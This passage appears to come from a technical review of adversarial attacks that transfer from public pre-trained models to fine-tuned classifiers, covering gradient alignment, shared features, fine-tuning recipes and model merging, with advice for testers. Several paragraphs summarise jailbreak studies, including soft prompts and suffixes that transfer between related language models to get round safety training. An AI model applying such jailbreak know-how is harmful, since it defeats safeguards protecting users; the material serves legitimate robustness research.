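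A score above zero does not prove that derived models are easier to fool than independent ones. If an example fools half of each group, it scores 0.25, the highest score possible when the two shares are equal. A score above 0.25 therefore shows that the example fools a larger share of the derived models, but a lower score can occur whether or not it does. At their largest perturbation budget, Lukas and colleagues' examples scored 0.24, although they fooled many more of the derived models than of the independent ones. The difference S − R is easier to interpret because it is zero when the two shares are equal.

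The score also depends heavily on which models the tester uses. Lukas and colleagues optimised their examples on 18 copies and 18 independent models. The examples scored almost perfectly on those 36 models, but averaged 0.49 at the smallest budget on models not used in the optimisation. A tester who designs examples this way needs to keep some models aside for the final measurement.

Because the aim was to identify stolen models, an example counts only if the copy gives the same wrong label as the original. This criterion works when both models do the same task. The examples still identified copies after Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned the original in four ways, including retraining all its layers, but always on the original task. For a fine-tuned model with new labels, a tester would have to count any error instead, which would probably raise R as well as S.

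## Explaining why fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses

An input change computed on the source model fools the target only if it also raises the target's loss. For a single small step, the size of that rise depends on how well the two models' gradients align. To explain inherited weaknesses, we therefore mostly need to explain why a fine-tuned model's gradients still resemble those of its source.

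### How much of an attack carries over

Let a and b be the gradients of the source's and the target's loss for the same image. FGSM on the source moves each of the d input values by ε in the direction of the sign of aᵢ. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

ε·Σ bᵢ·sign(aᵢ), summed over the d input values

A direct FGSM step on the target would raise its loss by ε·Σ|bᵢ|, because every sign would match the target's gradient. The three pixels in the earlier FGSM example had source gradients of 0.90, −0.02 and 0.30. If the target's gradients are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the transferred step raises the target's loss by 0.6ε and the direct step raises it by 0.8ε, ignoring clipping. The transferred step moves the second pixel the wrong way but still produces 75% of the direct step's rise, because the target's loss is not very sensitive to that pixel.

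For a whole image, suppose the pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, and correlation ρ. Given aᵢ, the expected value of bᵢ is ρ(σ_B/σ_A)aᵢ. The average of bᵢ·sign(aᵢ) is then ρσ_B√(2/π), and the average of |bᵢ| is σ_B√(2/π). Dividing one by the other gives a simple result:

expected rise from the transferred step = ρ × expected rise from the direct step

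If the gradients are unrelated, ρ is zero and the terms bᵢ·sign(aᵢ) tend to cancel, leaving a random fluctuation with a standard deviation of √d·σ_B. As a share of the direct rise, that is √(π/2)/√d, or about 1.25/√d. This is 2.3% for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input values, and 0.3% for one of 224 by 224 pixels. These figures are for independent pixels. Neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, which makes the fluctuation larger.

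A weak correlation can therefore be enough for an attack. In the linear example from the start, a direct step with ε = 8/255 raised the model's sum by about 4.8 on the small image. A step from a source with ρ = 0.1 would raise it by about 0.48, and a step from an unrelated source would typically shift it by 0.11 in either direction. On the larger image, with 49 times as many values, the correlated source's effect grows 49-fold to about 24, but the random shift grows only sevenfold to about 0.8.

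Demontis and colleagues derived a related result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* for attacks that limit the overall length of the change instead of the change per pixel. Here the ratio of the two rises is exactly the cosine of the angle between the gradients, with no assumption about their distribution. The rise in the target's loss is then the product of ε, the length of the target's gradient and this cosine. Only the cosine depends on which source the attacker uses. A longer target gradient makes the target easier to fool, both directly and from any source.

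### Where the calculation fails

The linear approximation becomes inaccurate when the loss curves noticeably within the budget. This probably happened in one of the 2020 results, where the transferred step of Zhang and colleagues did more damage to the USPS classifier at ε = 0.125 than the direct step did. Under the approximation, a transferred step can never do more damage than a direct one, because the direct step already uses the best signs.

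A formula in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), taken from earlier work by Yang and colleagues, allows for some curvature. It sets an upper limit on the chance of transfer, and the limit rises as this quantity shrinks:

ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²

B is the largest gradient length of either model, β measures how sharply their gradients can change, and S is the highest cosine between the gradients. More similar gradients, longer gradients and a more curved loss all loosen the limit. However, the factor multiplying εB rises only from 1.71 for perpendicular gradients to 2 for identical ones, so gradient similarity has little effect on the limit in the range that matters most. The limit applies only while the whole quantity is positive, which requires a small ε. Since it is an upper limit, a high value does not show that attacks will transfer.

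In attacks with many steps, two models' gradients may agree at the original image but disagree at later steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that, for tens of pairs of models under an iterated version of FGSM, the cosine between the two gradients tended to fall after the first few steps. This could explain why PGD did no better than FGSM in the Office-Home experiments when the adversarial images were generated on a ResNet-50. PGD did far better when they were generated on the target's own source model, which suggests that the gradients of a source and its fine-tuned version stay aligned for longer. Measuring the cosine at each step would test this directly.

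When the source and target have different labels, the source has no loss for the correct answer and a does not exist. The attacker then follows some other gradient, such as that of the distance between features, and ρ has to describe how well that gradient matches b. An owner can avoid the problem by working from the finished perturbation δ and computing

Σ bᵢδᵢ / (ε·Σ|bᵢ|)

on the target. This is the share of the largest possible first-order rise that the perturbation achieves, whatever method produced it. A perturbation of random signs gives the baseline.

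### Gradient size and gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues tested their formula on models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images, using linear models, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. They trained a simple and a complex version of each, controlling complexity mainly through regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. When the source and target gradients were better aligned, the transferred attack caused more errors relative to a direct attack on the target, as the formula predicts. Experiments on Android malware gave mostly the same results.

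The simple models had smaller gradients and were harder to fool directly, but they were also better sources on average. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to their loss changing less when they are retrained on a new sample of data. A complex model's loss has many accidental peaks, and an attack that climbs one of them may achieve nothing on a model without that peak. A fine-tuned target is different because it may have inherited its source's accidental peaks. The experiment cannot show whether that happens, since none of its models inherited weights.

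In experiments with larger networks, Mao and colleagues found that adversarial examples with larger gradients on the target tended to transfer better. It is unclear which causes which. They appear to have measured the gradient at the altered image, where it is often large because the attack has already lowered the target's confidence in the correct label.

Gradient size cannot explain the 2020 results on fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's gradients were mostly small, whereas those of the model trained from scratch had a length, ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂, above 2 for some images. If only size mattered, the fine-tuned model should have been harder to fool from any source, but attacks from its own source fooled it more easily than they fooled the model trained from scratch. If the fine-tuned model's gradient is half as long as the other model's, the source's gradient must align with it more than twice as well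 for the transferred attack to do more damage to the fine-tuned model. The small gradients therefore strengthen the case for alignment, at least for budgets small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

Sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee aligned gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports weak transfer between an ordinary and an adversarially trained model of the same design. According to the paper, an untargeted attack at the common budget of 16/255 may cause errors by degrading the image, even if the two models have no sensitive directions in common. The paper recommends testing alignment with a budget of 4/255 or with a targeted attack, since distortion alone is much less likely to produce the target label.

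### Fragile features from the source

Gradients may agree because the fine-tuned model still relies on features that its source learned. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues compared three ResNet-18 models for each task: the public ImageNet model, a fine-tuned version of it, and a model trained from scratch on the task's own images. They measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of two networks' features that correlate most strongly across the same images, then averages the correlations. On most of the seven datasets, the fine-tuned model's features were closer to those of the ImageNet model than to those of the model trained from scratch, even though the ImageNet model did a different task.

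They then used targeted universal perturbations to see which features each model relied on. For the model fine-tuned to recognize printed letters, the pattern that made it classify other letters as "A" looked like noise. The model answered "A" with 100% confidence even when it was shown only this pattern. The corresponding pattern for the model trained from scratch contained visible edges of an A.

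To find out when the fine-tuned model acquired this sensitivity, they applied its final pattern to versions of the model from earlier in the same training run. The pattern already worked very well after the first few batches, before the model could have learned much from the letters. This suggests that the sensitivity came from the ImageNet weights. However, a barely trained head might assign the same letter to many images regardless of the pattern, so the result should be compared with the early model's predictions on unaltered images.

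The most direct test used universal patterns computed on the ImageNet model. They clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but barely affected the models trained from scratch. Because a universal pattern is tailored to the model it was computed on, the researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models inherited specific fragile features from the ImageNet model.

This comparison rules out the possibility that the patterns would disrupt any classifier for the same task, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model got its features from the source model's weights. The models trained from scratch used no ImageNet data, and a second ImageNet model trained from different random initial weights might have learned much the same features. If so, patterns from either ImageNet model would disrupt the fine-tuned one.

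Zhang, Sang and colleagues also measured how sensitive an encoder's features are to changes in the image, dividing the change in the features by the largest change to any pixel. On letters, the result was 367.4 for the ImageNet encoder and 32.9 for an encoder trained on letters. By this measure, the ImageNet features are about eleven times as sensitive, which would help explain why the fine-tuned letter model was so weak under direct attack. But the measure also grows if an encoder outputs larger numbers, which a head can cancel by using smaller weights.

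### Fragile features from the data

Models can share fragile features without sharing any weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that image datasets contain many "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones. An attack that reverses a shared pattern then works on both models.

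They tested this by training models on images that look mislabelled. They altered each training image, say of a dog, slightly until a standard classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A person would still see a dog, so only the small perturbation connected the image with its new label. A new network trained only on these images did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

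| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing because every dog there might be labeled a cat and every cat a ship, so a network that learned the visible shapes would get the test images wrong. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that with random labels, a small part of the accuracy may come from traces of visible features that the perturbation also changes.

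To connect these fragile patterns with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. Normally trained versions of the architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that transfer depends on models learning the same fragile patterns. Not every adversarial example works this way, since Ilyas and colleagues also cite Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a model can't learn to classify.

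In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features lost most of their usefulness under self-supervised methods such as contrastive learning and masked image modelling, while ordinary features stayed useful. They describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. If that is right, transfer should depend on the pre-training method as well as the data, and an attack from a model trained with labels should transfer less well to a target built on a self-supervised encoder, even if both learned from ImageNet.

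Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a language model's safety training, transferred better between models with more similar internal representations. Transfer also increased when they trained the source model on the target's answers to harmless prompts. The source had inherited none of the target's weights, so learning to behave like the target was enough to increase transfer.

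### A shared region of weight space

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, which is another reason to expect similar gradients. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) measured distances in weight space for ResNet-50 models trained on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. Two models fine-tuned from ImageNet on the photographs were 193 units apart, compared with 815 for two models trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller for X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255.

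They also mixed the weights of two finished models in varying proportions:

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, for λ between 0 and 1

With two fine-tuned models, every mixture performed about as well as the originals, and some did slightly better. Both models therefore lie in the same low-loss region, or "basin". When the two models were trained from scratch, performance collapsed partway between them, even if they had started from the same random weights. So two models stay in one basin only if the weights they both start from have already been trained.

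The features show the same contrast, but they also show how much fine-tuning can change a model. The table gives the similarity of features on the X-ray task, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 for matching features and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Pair of models | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and its source | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
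| Two fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and from scratch | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.08 |
| Two from scratch | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned model and its public source are highly similar in the lower layers, but not across all layers as Neyshabur and colleagues describe. In the last block, their similarity is only 0.05, barely above the 0.04 for two models trained from scratch. An attack on the source's lower layers therefore has more inherited structure to exploit in such a target than an attack on its final features.

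Two fine-tuned X-ray models were also more similar to each other at every layer than either was to the public model. An attacker who has data like the owner's may therefore do better by fine-tuning a copy of the public model and crafting the attack on that copy. The digit experiments of 2020 seem to conflict with this, since the parent was a much better source than a sibling. But that sibling had trained on a different dataset from the target, while the two X-ray models had trained on the same one.

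Neyshabur and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so the link from a shared basin to shared weaknesses is an inference. They found that two fine-tuned models shared more mistakes on ordinary images than a fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch did. Distance in weight space can also be a misleading measure of how similar two models are, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its answers.

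*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from the same weights can end up in a few separate loss basins, and that models in the same basin tend to generalise in the same way. Matching up the models' neurons did not merge the basins. If weaknesses also depend on the basin, two models fine-tuned from the same public model could be vulnerable to different degrees.

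### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Two models can give identical answers while representing the input differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) shows why this matters with a pair of such models. The first turns an input x into H features φ(x) and applies a weight vector w. The second rotates the features and rotates its weights to match, so every answer stays the same.

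Any change to the input has the same effect on both models, so attacks on inputs transfer perfectly. Now suppose the attacker skips the input and adds a vector directly to the features. The most damaging vector of a given length points along w, and its effect on the second model, as a share of its effect on the first, is

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖²

where Q is the rotation. If Q is random, R has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/H. With 512 features, R is typically about 4% in either direction, and the chance that it exceeds 20% is below one in 10,000. This is the same geometry as the fluctuation between unrelated gradients, with features in place of pixels.

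The feature-space attacks described earlier change the image and use the features only to decide how, so they are not attacks on representations in this sense. In this model, the two encoders' features differ by a rotation, which leaves the angles and distances between feature vectors unchanged. An image that distorts the first encoder's features therefore distorts the second's equally, so such attacks can transfer between independent encoders, although Gupta and colleagues note that real encoders differ by more than a rotation.

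In experiments on ten ResNet18 models with different random starts, adversarial changes to the image transferred, but changes to the internal features mostly did not. Fine-tuned models behaved differently when Gupta and colleagues tested a Llama language model with three billion parameters and 12 checkpoints from three short fine-tuning runs. They attacked each with a "soft prompt", 80 artificial vectors placed in front of a harmful request. The soft prompts often worked as well on the other versions as on the one they came from, but they almost never transferred between independently developed models.

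The features that two versions produced for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. CKA was a poorer guide, reaching 0.99 for some independent pairs, because it ignores the rotations that stop these attacks from transferring. The fine-tuning lasted at most 800 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how long the features would stay aligned under heavier training. The strength of the attacks also varied greatly between attempts.

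### Predictions that separate the explanations

A small attack transfers through aligned gradients, whatever made them align. Competing explanations attribute the transfer to similar training data, inherited weights, or a target so sensitive that it needs little alignment. A "twin" of the source, with the same architecture and pre-training data but a different random initialization, would help distinguish these explanations.

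| Test | Similar data | Inherited weights | Large gradients in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the target from the twin | Almost as successful as from the source | Much less successful | Almost as successful |
| Divide transferred errors by direct errors | High for the source and the twin | High only for the source | No higher than for a control |
| Add a vector found on the source to the target's features | Mostly fails | Works | Mostly fails |

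Existing results suggest that both data and weights contribute. Shared pre-training helped attacks on deepfake detectors even when the architectures differed, and most of the advantage on eye photographs remained when the architecture changed. Inherited weights can't explain either result. The soft prompts, however, worked only between models derived from the same weights. On Office-Home, PGD did much better with the exact source model, which also suggests that weights matter, though the architecture may account for some of the advantage.

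Another way to test the explanations is to remove the alignment and see what is left. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, did this with speech-recognition models. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary recordings and on adversarial ones computed on its public source. To first order, this training minimises

average of ℓ_B + ε·(b·u)

where u is the direction of the attack on the source. It teaches the target to ignore that one direction, without making it less sensitive in general.

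That direction accounts for only part of the inherited weakness, because the specially trained model was still vulnerable to attacks built on related models. On Polish speech, an ordinary fine-tuned version of the public model Whisper Medium had a word error rate of 86.7% under attacks built on the public model. The specially trained version's rate was only 22.4% under the same attacks, compared with 11.0% on clean recordings. But it rose to 57.6% when the attacker fine-tuned a defended copy of the public model and built the attacks on that copy instead. Nafez and colleagues found the same pattern in the other five combinations of model and language they tested this way.

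The public model's gradient therefore captures only part of what two models fine-tuned from it have in common. But the copy and the target shared defensive training as well as an origin, and adversarial training can itself make models more alike. Repeating the attack with a defended copy of an unrelated speech model would show how much of the remaining weakness comes from the common source.

A tester without a twin can use pre-training checkpoints to study whether attacks transfer because of a shared basin or similar data. Neyshabur and colleagues found that a model enters its final basin only partway through pre-training. The tester could fine-tune one target from each of several checkpoints and attack every target with examples made on the finished public model. If the shared basin matters, attacks should succeed much more often once the starting checkpoint lies inside it. If similar data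 is enough, attacks should work even on a target that started from a very early checkpoint, provided the tester continued pre-training it on the same images in a new random order before fine-tuning.

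## How the fine-tuning recipe changes the transfer rate

If attacks transfer because a fine-tuned model stays close to its source, how often they succeed should depend on which weights the owner updates, for how long, at what learning rate and on what data. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* covers more combinations of these choices than any other study of attacks through a public encoder, although it compares only two ways of training.

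### Stand-ins for a target whose recipe is unknown

The researchers took 21 public encoders, all pre-trained without labels, and built classifiers from each for four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pets and flowers). For each dataset, they trained either all the weights or only the new head, using heads of one and three layers, which makes 16 classifiers per encoder and 336 in all. The published total is 352, and a second set of 16 from one encoder, trained for a separate test, would explain the difference.

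Each classifier served in turn as the target. The attacker knows the target's encoder but perhaps not the rest of the recipe, so they fine-tune a stand-in from the same encoder, guessing the missing details, and run PGD on it. Suppose the owner trained only a three-layer head on pets. An attacker who guesses everything correctly except which layers were trained would also use a three-layer head and pet data, but would train the encoder too. Comparing the resulting attack with a white-box attack on the target shows how much the wrong guess weakens the attack. Sixteen classifiers form 240 ordered pairs per encoder, or about 5,000 in total, so the study's 20,000 comparisons must include several attacks on each pair.

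A wrong guess about which weights the owner had trained reduced the transfer rate most, followed by a wrong guess about the dataset and then about the number of layers in the head. The dataset's place in this ranking is less certain than the other two, because a stand-in model trained on flowers has no output for a breed of cat, and the researchers don't explain how they computed its loss on pet images.

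Attacks from stand-ins worked nearly as well as a white-box attack on targets where only the head was trained. They were much weaker against fully trained targets, and matching the owner's recipe made almost no difference there. Guessing the training mode must therefore matter mostly for head-only targets. A head-only stand-in computes exactly the same features as these targets because both keep the original encoder, while full training changes the stand-in's encoder.

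### Attacking the encoder directly

The attacker can also skip the stand-in and use the cosine attack on the public encoder. This worked better than attacking almost any of the stand-ins and came fairly close to a white-box attack.

In a separate test, the researchers trained two sets of classifiers from one encoder, a ResNet-50, using the same recipes but different batch sizes. One set served as stand-ins for the other. Attacks crafted on the public encoder worked at least as well on average as attacks crafted on the stand-ins, and the researchers concluded that having the encoder's weights is equivalent to knowing everything else about the target. But the stand-ins were also built from those weights, so the test supports only the narrower conclusion that an attacker who already has the encoder gains little by repeating the owner's fine-tuning. Testing the broader claim would require stand-ins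 trained with the owner's recipe from a different encoder.

The result also casts doubt on the idea that fine-tuning a copy on similar data would give the attacker a better source, which the features of Neyshabur and colleagues' X-ray models had suggested. However, the two attacks had different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of source.

The success rates need careful interpretation because they include errors the target makes without an attack, and the study doesn't report the target's accuracy without one. On CIFAR-10, the average transfer rate was between 48% and 63% for 16 of the encoders, but between 88% and 90% for the five that were trained to colour greyscale images. On CIFAR-100, those five reached 98% to 99%. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, so the classifiers built on these five encoders did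 little better than chance under attack, and the same may have been true without an attack.

The researchers also claim that the encoder attack beats a strong query attack with a sizeable budget. Their baseline was Square, a random search that alters square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. They allowed it ten queries per image, although they put the usual budget at 1,000 to 100,000. Even TES, which uses a public model to guide its search, often needed hundreds. The encoder attack may well beat a query attack with a typical budget, but this experiment shows only that it beats Square when Square is limited to ten queries per image.

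### Staying close to the source

*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) gives exact figures for a wider range of recipes, using ResNet18 classifiers for five tasks. The attack alters an image until one unit in the public model's last feature layer responds very strongly and the others hardly at all. Two of the recipes train all the weights but penalise departures from the public model, L2SP in the weights and DELTA in the features. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that the attack made each target misclassify.

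| Recipe | Dogs | Birds | Actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 96% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| Full training | 89% | 50% | 74% | 55% | 14% |
| Full training with L2SP | 94% | 50% | 92% | 67% | 17% |
| Full training with DELTA | 96% | 59% | 94% | 80% | 44% |
| From scratch | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 3% |

The perturbation budget was 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 102 intensity steps, large enough to visibly damage a photograph. The models trained from scratch still withstood almost every altered image, so this damage can't explain the high transfer rates in the other rows.

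Full training reduced the success rate on every task, but by very different amounts. DELTA had the best ordinary accuracy of the five recipes on every task, but lost some or most of that protection. Across all the models, attacks succeeded less often the further the weights or features had moved from the public model. This is a correlation between models that also differ in their data and training settings, but using the two penalties comes close to an experiment because they are designed to change the distance.

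### Distance from the source's task

The public model had already learned more of the features needed to classify dogs than flowers. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, and Chin and colleagues' dog classifier was slightly more accurate with a frozen encoder (84.2%) than after full training (81.8%). On flowers, full training raised accuracy from 88.5% to 95.7%.

Gangwal and Sharma (2025), in *Merge Now, Regret Later*, make a similar comparison with a newer kind of model, CLIP, which matches pictures with written descriptions and can therefore classify images for a new task from the names of the classes. They tested versions of CLIP fine-tuned separately for seven tasks. The last column gives the share of each version's answers that changed under an iterative attack computed on the public CLIP.

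| Task | Accuracy of public CLIP | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 60% | 78% | 87% |
| Aerial scenes | 61% | 96% | 70% |
| Satellite land use | 46% | 100% | 69% |
| Textures | 44% | 79% | 54% |
| Traffic signs | 33% | 99% | 31% |
| Handwritten digits | 48% | 100% | 21% |
| House numbers | 32% | 97% | 20% |

The attack worked best on cars, where fine-tuning improved accuracy least, and worst on house numbers, where it improved accuracy a great deal. Satellite images don't fit this pattern well. The share of changed answers also includes images the target had misclassified before the attack, which matters most for cars and textures. Still, a model owner whose task resembles the source's can't rely on full fine-tuning to protect the model.

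### Training length and learning rate

Chin and colleagues updated each fully trained model 30,000 times, using 64 images per update. The dog task had about 12,000 training images and the flower task about 2,000, so training took about 160 passes through the dog data and 940 through the flower data. Part of the difference between the two tasks could therefore come from the number of passes rather than each task's distance from ImageNet. For each task, they also chose whichever learning rate, 0.005 or 0.01, gave the higher accuracy, so their results don't isolate the learning rate's effect either.

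Light fine-tuning can leave a model vulnerable to transferred attacks, as Wang and colleagues showed in their ants-and-bees test. But longer fine-tuning isn't reliably safer, since Ban and Dong's STL10 model became more vulnerable to perturbed images as it trained.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* compares success rates before and after full training for six encoders, with a generator trained on CIFAR10 and targets for STL10. The rate fell by at most about two percentage points for five of them, but from 98.93% to 70.65% for the sixth, which was pre-trained with a method called ReSSL. The researchers attribute the high rates to small weight changes but publish no measurement of those changes. They left out four of their ten encoders, including the three on which the attack had been weakest with frozen weights, so the published rates may overstate how well the attack survives full training.

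None of these experiments varied only the learning rate. A higher rate should move the weights further in the same number of updates, which would probably weaken the attack, but this is an inference from the correlation with distance.

### LoRA and adapters

LoRA and adapters fall between head-only and full training, because they can change the features without changing the public weights. Zheng and colleagues compared them with full training on three public vision transformers and ten datasets. The table gives average error rates, and those without an attack are calculated from the published accuracies.

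| Attack | Full training | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Universal perturbation | 51% | 63% | 67% |
| NRDM, fixed layer | 82% | 86% | 93% |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | 93% | 95% | 95% |

The transfer rate of the universal perturbation differs by 12 points between full training and LoRA, even though the two kinds of model have the same average accuracy without an attack. The strongest attack transfers at nearly the same rate whichever recipe is used, but it fools nearly every model, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

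The most striking case, also not visible in the averages, is house numbers. The universal perturbation computed on the DINO encoder caused errors on 5% of these images after full training, 87% after LoRA and 85% after AdaptFormer. All three models were 96% or 97% accurate on unperturbed images. Full training had evidently changed the features that the perturbation exploited, but LoRA and AdaptFormer had not. Zheng and colleagues found that the features of LoRA and AdaptFormer models stayed closer to those of the public model.

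When Zheng and colleagues started from an adversarially trained encoder, all the attacks succeeded much less often, but their success rate was still almost ten percentage points higher with LoRA than with full training.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, found a far larger gap. They fine-tuned three public encoders on ImageNet, with either rank-8 LoRA or full training, and tested them on images from ten easily recognised classes. They used two attacks: one distorts the public encoder's features without using labels, and the other also uses a classification head for that encoder. The figures are accuracy under attack, so higher is better for the model's owner.

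| Encoder | Attack | Frozen encoder | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Features only | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| DINOv2 | With a head | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Features only | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MAE | With a head | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Features only | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| MSN | With a head | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

Full training defeats most of the attacks tested by Pulfer and colleagues, but the strongest attack in the study by Zheng and colleagues still made fully trained models wrong 93% of the time. Perturbation size probably explains part of the difference. Pulfer and colleagues held image quality at 40 decibels, a measure based on the average squared change per pixel, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 intensity steps. Zheng and colleagues allowed changes of up to ten steps, and PGD tends to push many pixels close to the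 limit.

The attacks also used different layers. Pulfer and colleagues distorted the encoder's output, while Zheng and colleagues searched for the weakest layers, which were often lower down. In Neyshabur and colleagues' X-ray models, full training changed the upper layers most, so it would weaken an attack on the output more than an attack on lower layers. ImageNet also has over a million training images, far more than most of the datasets in the other study, and may have moved the weights further from their starting values. Running both attacks on the same models at the same budgets would show which of these differences matters.

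A public encoder with a head for the target's task is in effect a head-only stand-in. Against the fully trained MAE and MSN models, attacks using this stand-in did about ten points more damage than attacks on features alone. In the 352-model study, by contrast, the encoder attack had the advantage. Because these results conflict, a tester who has labelled images for the target's task should try both attacks.

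### Merging fine-tuned models

Some owners don't fine-tune at all and instead combine models that others have fine-tuned from the same source. If θ₀ is the public model's weights and θₜ the weights after fine-tuning on task t, a common method called task arithmetic gives

θ = θ₀ + λ·Σ (θₜ − θ₀), summed over the T tasks

Plain weight averaging is the case λ = 1/T. The merged model can do all T tasks, but usually less well than the separate models.

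Gangwal and Sharma merged their seven CLIP models in several ways and attacked the merged models using either the public CLIP or the model fine-tuned for the task as the source. The second source is realistic if the merged model's owner downloads the fine-tuned models from a public repository, where an attacker could upload one in the hope that someone will merge it. The table gives averages over the seven tasks, calculated from the published rates for the researchers' strongest attack. TIES resolves conflicts between the models' changes before merging them, and AdaMerging learns a separate λ for each model.

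| Target | Accuracy | Answers changed from public CLIP | Answers changed from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 93% | 50% | 98% (white-box) |
| Weight averaging | 66% | 76% | 94% |
| Task arithmetic | 73% | 64% | 93% |
| TIES | 74% | 69% | 94% |
| AdaMerging | 79% | 65% | 95% |

Merging made the models more vulnerable to attacks crafted on the public CLIP, and averaging had the largest effect. A plausible reason is that averaging undoes much of the fine-tuning. If the seven changes θₜ − θ₀ are equally long and roughly at right angles to one another, the averaged model is 1/√7, or 38%, as far from the public weights as each separate model. A model made by adding the sum of the changes, scaled by λ = 0.3, to the public weights would be 79% as far.

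Lower accuracy may account for part of the increase. Any changed answer counts as a success, and a less accurate model is probably less sure of its answers, so they may change more easily. A test with random noise of the same size would show how much this matters.

An attacker who has one of the merged models can attack the target almost as successfully as with white-box access, and the choice among the four merging methods made little difference. Gangwal and Sharma conclude that stronger merging increases transfer, but in these averages AdaMerging is only about one point worse than task arithmetic, and weight averaging, the weakest method, is the most exposed to attacks from the public model.

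The headline relative success rate, above 95%, is the attack's success rate on merged models divided by its success rate on the source. For textures, with the public CLIP as the source, this ratio is 194% because the attack changed only 33% of the source's answers, so the absolute rates are easier to interpret.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that attack prompts transfer much better between merged language models built from the same pre-trained model than between those built from different ones.

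### What an evaluator should vary

An owner who hasn't yet chosen a fine-tuning recipe can compare several with a moderate amount of compute. The adversarial images depend only on the source model, so the tester can make them once and reuse them on every target. For example, comparing head-only training, LoRA and full training, each with two learning rates and three random seeds, takes 18 training runs. Saving the model at four points in each run gives 72 targets and shows how training length affects transfer without extra runs.

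Each recipe also needs its own control, a model trained the same way from an unrelated encoder. If the owner plans to reuse the recipe, the test should include one task close to the source model's task and one far from it.

The tester should include small perturbation budgets, such as 2/255 and 4/255, because at larger ones a strong attack may fool every target and hide the differences between recipes. A universal perturbation is worth including for the same reason. For each target, the tester should also record the accuracy on unperturbed inputs and how far each layer's weights and features have moved from the source. These distances would help explain why one recipe is safer than another.

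When the target has already been fine-tuned, the tester can vary only the source model and the attack. The tester should attack the public encoder at several layers, then attack two surrogates for the target, one with only its head trained and one fully trained. If the target is a merged model, the tester should also use every publicly available model that was merged into it as a source.

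## Repeating the test on segmentation, speech and language models

An image classifier gives one label per image, so an attack either succeeds or fails. A segmentation model labels every pixel and a speech recogniser returns a whole sentence, so their outputs can be partly wrong. The tester must decide how wrong an output has to be to count as a success, or report the average drop in quality.

### Models fine-tuned from Segment Anything

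The Segment Anything Model, or SAM, is a public model that outlines objects in images. A small decoder, which takes the place of a classification head, turns the encoder's features into masks that mark each object's pixels. Owners who adapt SAM usually fine-tune the encoder and train a new decoder. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, attacked three kinds of adapted model using only the public SAM. They altered each image in ten steps to distort the encoder's features, with a budget of 10, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale.

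Each task has its own measure of success. For organs in CT scans, Xia and colleagues used the Dice score:

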